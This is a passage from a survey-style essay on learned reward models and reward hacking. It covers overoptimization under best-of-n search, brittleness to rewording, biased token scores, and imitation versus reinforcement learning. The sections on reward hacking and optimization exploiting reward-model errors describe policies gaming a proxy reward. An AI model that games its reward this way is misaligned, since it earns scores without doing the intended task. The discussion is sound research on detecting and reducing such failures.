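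A similar test had a better outcome in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adds a learned correction to a faulty reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The paper still recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as was used during the repair.

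### Reusing rewards across languages and models

The most encouraging results on reuse come from language models. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve policies that wrote in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. For some language pairs, people preferred the improved policy's outputs to the original policy's more than 70 percent of the time.

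The summarization tests covered 30 pairings of a reward model with a policy in a different language. With best-of-n sampling, the summaries the reward model chose won an average of 58.8 percent of comparisons judged by a language model, where 50 percent would mean no gain. Reward models trained on machine-translated judgments did slightly worse, at 57.5 percent.

A foreign-language reward model sometimes worked better than one in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model scores certain words in its own language too highly, and that a policy writing in another language rarely uses them. Their evidence is slight, since a simple count of the words in a text explained nearly as much of the variation in scores across languages (63 percent) as within a language (65 percent).

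Two differences probably help explain why these rewards transferred when the HalfCheetah rewards often didn't. The language reward models started from a pretrained multilingual model, which already represented similar meanings in similar ways, while the robot's reward was a small network trained from scratch. The language policies also started out competent and changed fairly little during training.

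Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a reward model can be reused, though. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or were trained on different prompts. The mismatch in base models did the most harm, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap". A mismatch doesn't always prevent improvement, since the policy discriminator of Dou and colleagues improved four different language models.

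### Small changes in wording

A reward model can also misjudge an answer that means the same as one it judges correctly. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to the questions and answers in RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Wu and colleagues tested ten of RewardBench's top reward models, three of them generative.

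All ten models lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance under some of the changes. In the benchmark's math problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. The most accurate of the seven ordinary reward models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports the same tests on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and cites the large drops as a reason to train specifically for robustness.

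One reason for this sensitivity is that each distinct string of tokens is a separate state. Pan and colleagues point out that even a slight rewording gives the reward model a state it has probably never seen.

As a simple remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by this model and by a standard reward model trained on the same data.

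| Kind of question | Standard, original wording | Standard, changed | With penalty, original wording | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty also helped with changes that were not paraphrases, such as typos. But it lowered accuracy on the original wording, and the standard model remained better on safety questions even after the changes. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or supplied such answers for further training, the one with the penalty led to better output. Its output won up to 59 percent of comparisons judged by a language model.

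### The highest and lowest scores

An optimizer searches for the outputs that a reward model scores highest, so it makes sense to find out what those outputs are. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

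Two reward models from the same developer gave very different scores. One scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, while the other put "freedom" first. The first gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think that names for minority groups score badly because they appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

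They also compared the reward models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 people had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other. People ranked the universe first, while the reward models put it around 320th on average, and one put "Sports bra" first. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the website's users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures that the reward models didn't.

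A search of longer answers found higher scores. The reward model that gave "LOVE" about 4.6 points gave 9.4 to a three-token string of two asterisks and "LIFE." Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical. A policy that stays close to normal writing would seldom produce them, so they show what unlimited optimization could produce rather than what chatbots usually learn.

The base model explains part of the disagreement between reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reward models built on Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than those built on Gemma, which favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even when the preference data and training were identical. It was already present in the probabilities of the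 pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data.

### Do the failures weaken the case for inferring rewards?

A critic can argue that large pretrained policies do undercut the case for inferring rewards, because optimizing a new policy against a learned reward pushes it into the situations where that reward is least reliable. The HalfCheetah results are the best evidence for this. The original case for inferring rewards was that a reward would still work when the environment changed, but the rewards learned in HalfCheetah could not even train a new policy in the environment they came from.

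This is too strong as a general claim, though. Reward models worked across languages, corrected rewards trained new policies well, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments early optimization improved on the copied policy. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that a learned reward is reliable only within some distance of its data. How much this limit matters after a change depends on how far the new best behavior is from the old.

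### Better inference as a cure

Advocates of inferring rewards can draw the opposite conclusion, that the failures call for better data and better inference, because the theory of recovery gives us reason to distrust rewards fitted to narrow data. For example, if correct answers always come in a box, the data can't show whether they were preferred for being correct or for being boxed, just as one demonstration in the hall with two exits couldn't show whether the prize or the left exit mattered.

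Better inference did help in several experiments, including the one that averaged five networks and the one that penalized different scores for paraphrases. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a single label for a whole answer doesn't show which part of the answer earned it. A reward model can then fit the labels by relying on something irrelevant, such as length. The paper's method scores the answer after every token and pushes neighboring scores closer together when the next token was easy to predict. With 40,000 training examples, the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0 to 75.8 percent. Training without it on 400,000 examples gave only 73.2 percent.

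A step in Aouad and colleagues' proof supports this view. If the learned reward for each answer is the average of the values the data leave possible, weighted by their probability, then any policy's expected score equals its expected intended reward. More optimization against this reward can stop helping, but it can't do harm on average. In the grid with two rooms, such a reward would give the unvisited room an ordinary value instead of a falsely high one.

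But calculating that average requires knowing in advance how likely different rewards are. In practice, much of that prior judgment comes from the pretrained model, and the comparison of Llama and Gemma shows that different models lead to different rewards from the same data. The practical remedies also solve only part of the problem. Even with the paraphrase penalty, a reward model lost almost 16 points on reworded reasoning questions.

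The theory also did not predict all of these failures. Skalse and Abate's negative results concern changes in the dynamics or the discount factor, but the HalfCheetah rewards failed with both unchanged. Limited data and the network's errors are more likely causes. Improving inference may fix those, but that is an engineering problem the 2000 argument did not address.

### Policies trained on the same data

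A third possibility is that brittleness favors neither side, because policies fitted to the same data also fail outside it. The clearest support comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and similar methods that use no separate reward model. As policies trained this way moved away from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, following the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. A length penalty didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

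Other comparisons that used the same data for both methods support the same conclusion. In Razin and colleagues' tests, explicit and implicit reward models both lost accuracy when the wording or language of chat answers changed. When Villin and colleagues used demonstrations from only one environment, learned rewards and cloned policies both did badly in new environments.

However, DPO differs from imitation and can keep raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones after the policy has moved away from the data. Its failures show that optimizing for preferences is risky with or without a reward model, but not that imitation carries the same risk.

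### Why optimization finds errors that copying does not

Suppose a policy gives a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores this answer above every good one. Best-of-$n$ sampling then picks the bad answer whenever it appears among the $n$ candidates, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the system picks the bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
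| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but the search becomes more thorough. A policy that copies the original gives the bad answer about once in 1,000 attempts however often people use it, because nothing in its training favors that answer over others. Its errors can compound, but they aren't selected for looking good to a judge. It loses this protection if someone searches its probabilities for high-scoring text, as Rafailov and colleagues found when a wider beam search made summaries worse.

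Best-of-$n$ sampling makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was before, so the average size of the reward model's errors can grow at most $n$-fold. Learned rewards and copied policies are therefore roughly comparable under light optimization, and the neutral reading is about right. That reading is wrong under heavy optimization, because even rare errors in the reward can come to dominate the policy's behavior.

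The same search also finds rare successes. If one answer in 1,000 solves a hard problem and the reward model correctly scores it highest, sampling 1,000 answers finds a solution 63 percent of the time, while a copied policy still succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Whether optimization helps depends on whether successes or reward model errors are more common among the highest-scoring answers. In Gao and colleagues' curves, real improvements outweighed errors at first, but errors later outweighed improvements. A benchmark of fixed answers can't locate that turning point, because nobody has searched those answers for the reward model's mistakes. This is a good reason to follow McKinney and colleagues' recommendation and test learned rewards by training new policies on them.

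## Why pretrained policies are still trained on rewards

Despite the risks of optimizing a reward, developers seldom stop at imitation. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice in both robotics and language as cloning a large set of demonstrations and then fine-tuning the result, typically by reinforcement learning. A defender of rewards can therefore reply that today's systems are not evidence that imitation alone is enough. Even π0.7, which was trained by imitation, learned partly from the runs of a policy that reinforcement learning had improved. But this reply supports the old case for inferring rewards only if rewards play the role in these systems that Ng and Russell had in mind, and mostly they play a different one.

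### Transfer, improvement and discovery

A reward can be useful in three ways, which the six-square grid illustrates. First, it can help an agent do the task in a new environment. When the wall went up, the agent could use the reward to plan another route. Second, it can improve a policy in an environment where it already works. If a policy copied from demonstrators turns the wrong way one time in ten, practice with the reward could make it as reliable as they are. Third, it can help an agent outperform its demonstrators. If they had only ever taken the long route, for a return of 6, an agent that explores could discover the short route and earn 8.

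The classic argument for inferring rewards is about transfer to a new environment. Improvement and discovery are good reasons to want a reward, but neither requires the environment to change.

The source of the reward also matters. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts training on human feedback, which relies on learned reward models, with training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is correct. A person writes the check, for example as an answer key or unit tests, so no one has to infer the reward from behavior. The check can be incomplete, since code may pass every test and still have a bug, but an answer key doesn't become less accurate when a policy starts writing in an unfamiliar style. Success with written rewards shows that optimizing a good reward works, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can infer one from demonstrations or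 comparisons.

Many tasks have no such check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that research on verifiable rewards is mostly limited to domains that have one, while training on open-ended prompts relies on human preferences.

### Changed rules and changed pictures

The best-known evidence that rewards help a policy generalize is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025). The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts both text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation equal to 24. In the other, it followed written directions through city streets. One copy of the model was trained further by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavior cloning on a chosen set of examples. Another copy started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but practiced with a reward from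 a program that checked its answers.

The researchers then changed the rules or the pictures. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the permitted actions changed from compass directions to turns such as "slightly left". The visual tests replaced black suits with red ones, and New York with cities around the world. The table gives scores in percent. In the rows on action names, the score is the share of single steps that were correct.

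| What changed | Starting model | After imitation | After practice with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Action names, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Action names, streets as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Imitation made the model worse on every test, while practice improved it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this result as a clear answer to which method generalizes.

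However, practice raised scores under the new card values by only 3 to 3.5 points, and it depended on earlier imitation. Without supervised fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed because the base model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. After too much fine-tuning, practice couldn't restore performance under the new rules. The checking program also gave feedback and let the model try again. In a separate comparison with equal computation, practice with ten rounds of checking raised the score under the new card values by 6 points, compared with only half a point for one round.

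Chu and colleagues took a policy that had practiced under the old rules and ran it unchanged under the new ones, so the policy itself transferred. Testing the old argument, which the experiment resembles, would have required re-optimizing a reward after the rules changed, through more practice with a checker that counted a king as 13. Their result is about how to train a policy that transfers. It also doesn't hold everywhere, since reinforcement learning in the original setting did not make robot policies more robust to moved cameras on the simulated table.

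### What the imitated examples lacked

Later studies traced much of imitation's failure to the training examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure with the card game and with Sokoban. A model that had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" solved 98 percent of simple Sokoban puzzles. When new instructions told it to answer with the numbers 1 to 4, it solved none. When the new instructions stayed in place but the game accepted only the old words, it solved 93 percent. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training, which is another case of causal confusion.

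The remedy was to vary that part of the prompt by using random words for the four moves and different values for the face cards. Some models also learned from worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives a Qwen model's success rates in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, usual words | Sokoban, numbers | Cards, usual values | Cards, 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 61 | 6 |
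| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 78 | 7 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief imitation | 90 | 69 | 93 | 80 |

Varied prompts solved the problem in Sokoban but hardly helped with the new card values, which required arithmetic with numbers the model had not practiced. For those values, the model needed examples of reasoning. With both varied prompts and reasoning examples, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on nearly every test, though a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning was the best at a harder game with five cards.

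Two other studies found that earlier comparisons had given imitation too little training or too little data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,480 worked math solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at math but gained little elsewhere, and some of its other scores had fallen. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a coding test and from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on a science test. Weaker models gained much less and tended to copy the solutions' length but not their useful habits, such as checking a step and going back. Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

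*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation when both use the same number of examples. Its reinforcement learning setup generates eight attempts at each problem, while a typical imitation dataset has one correct solution. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with reinforcement learning raised its average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one solution per problem did worse. Imitating about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts, to match the total number that reinforcement learning had generated, closed it, perhaps because wrong attempts often contain correct steps.

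These studies refute the general claim that imitation only memorizes, but they don't show that rewards are unnecessary, because rewards helped produce the best examples. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, imitation did better than reinforcement learning when 90 percent of the examples came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and the rest from a larger model.

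### Improving π0.5 with an inferred reward

The rewards in these language-model studies came from programs. Scherer and colleagues instead inferred their rewards from demonstrations, so their work is the best recent evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can help a large pretrained policy.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on six simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and then froze it. A small second policy, cloned from the same demonstrations, supplied the coherent reward. At each step, the robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions. Only the small policy changed during practice. The reward is dense, meaning it scores every movement, whereas a check for success gives no guidance until the task is done.

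The combined policy succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on five of the six tasks. The largest gain was on Threading, which requires a precise insertion, where success rose from 14 to 92 percent. Nut Assembly, a long task, hardly improved. Most of the methods that practiced with a sparse reward initially lost some of π0.5's skill, but this method avoided that loss on all six tasks. The strongest of these methods, ResFit, matched this method on three tasks and beat it on one.

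Scherer and colleagues also tested whether more demonstrations would have worked as well. On a real robot, π0.5 had to push a cube along a marked track using a rounded tip, which the cube easily slid off. After 50,000 steps of practice, or about 28 minutes, the robot succeeded almost every time. When π0.5 trained on 50,000 additional steps of demonstrations instead, it succeeded only about half the time.

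This is a real success for an inferred reward, but it shows improvement rather than transfer, because the robot practiced the demonstrated tasks with the same body and in the same surroundings. If an obstacle blocked the track, the coherent reward would give no guidance on getting around it, because it is zero in unfamiliar states and tied to the old dynamics elsewhere. It is also poorly suited to discovery. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that their method still optimizes an imitation objective and will reinforce a demonstrator's bad habits, such as hesitating. The learning algorithm also used a written check, the simulator's signal that a task was complete.

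*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi et al., 2026) also improved a robot policy with a learned reward, a classifier that judged whether the robot had succeeded. The policy stayed frozen while a small network learned to adjust the random noise from which it generates actions. The network trained entirely on a world model's predictions. Over eight simulated tasks learned in sequence, the average success rate rose from 63.7 to 74.8 percent. Fine-tuning the policy itself on the same sequence reduced the average to 11.7 percent, because learning each task damaged performance on the others.

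### Learning from consequences

Some researchers think imitation will always need rewards to go further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents must learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what they already think will work, so an agent trained on those ratings can't discover a better recipe that the rater doesn't appreciate. A person who instead tastes the cake and reports how it was gives the agent what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward.

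Their best evidence comes from systems that made discoveries. AlphaProof, a program that reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. Both programs were trained on rewards that came from fixed rules, so neither shows that inferring rewards works.

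For everyday goals, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to turn measurements into a reward. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being. This brings back the problem of inferring a reward from limited evidence. If the user reports being more satisfied in weeks with both more sleep and more steps, those reports aren't enough to determine which of the two matters. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply, accepts their picture of future AI but strongly disputes that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

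Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) go further in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* and argue that rewards should replace much of pretraining. They worry that a network trained to predict text learns superficial patterns that later practice can't undo. Their example is Go, where AlphaGo began by imitating human games and was surpassed by AlphaZero, which didn't. They repeated the comparison on a nine-by-nine board, and their results supported the view that starting from experts' games restricts later exploration.

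They also asked six language models to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages. Given one example in the first language, OpenAI's o1 wrote a correct program to print a two-letter word 71 percent of the time, while none of the others succeeded more than 3 percent of the time. Han and colleagues attribute this to o1's extensive reinforcement learning. But o1 wrote a correct program to sort a list only 1 percent of the time, and it failed completely at two tasks in the second language. Because o1 had also started from ordinary pretraining, its lead supports adding rewards after pretraining rather than starting with them.

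Training from scratch on rewards is much harder in language than in Go. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, a network that chooses at random has about one chance in $10^{46}$ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. Han and colleagues accept that this makes learning from scratch infeasible in natural language. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens and moving to language later.

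### Bringing out what pretraining supplied

The opposing view is that pretraining supplies the general ability and rewards only bring it out. The way these models practice makes this plausible. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same problem and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

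If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new kinds of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

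The same paper describes an earlier study that gave models many attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning often raised the success rate for a single attempt, but with many attempts the original model did as well or better. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raises its success rate to one in two makes the model far more useful, but hardly changes which problems it can solve given many attempts.

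Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that changing a small share of a model's tokens can reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from a hard math competition, reinforcement learning had raised a Qwen model's average success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the original model write the solutions but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4 percent of positions. This raised the success rate to 18.4 percent, about nine tenths of the full gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its success rate to 13.2 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models combined solved 67.5 percent of the problems, and the trained model alone solved 61.4 percent.

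The original model could supply most of the tokens itself, but the few borrowed tokens contributed to its success. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word and used the original model's first choice at the points of disagreement, the success rate was only 14.7 percent.

How much a model gains from training on rewards also depends on what it learned beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models, which had strong pretraining in math and science, generalized in those subjects even with little training data or when some of the rewards were wrong. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph problems.

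In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best evidence that rewards can also create new abilities. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language, using only examples that applied one rule at a time, such as shortening "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit, and rewarded it for ending on the right symbol. The model discovered that it could combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", though its pretraining examples contained no shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the reward-trained model could reliably find solutions within 16.

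Imitating its own successful attempts helped the model less than reinforcement learning did. A successful attempt may include an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it makes a step less likely if that step is more common in them than in successful ones.

But the shortcuts depended on pretraining that had taught the model to chain single steps into longer simplifications. This experiment, in which the reward was again a written check, supports a position between the two views: pretraining provides the parts, and a reward can lead a model to combine them in new ways.

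If practice builds on what a policy already does, a policy that imitates too exactly can be a poor starting point. Suppose a demonstrator takes a useful action 5 percent of the time in some state, and the demonstrations visit that state ten times. There is a 60 percent chance that the action never appears. A policy that matches the observed frequencies will then never take it, so practice never tests whether it works. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train the policy to act more randomly where demonstrations are scarce and to imitate closely where they are plentiful. In simulated and real robot tasks, this made later reinforcement learning significantly more effective without making the initial policy worse.
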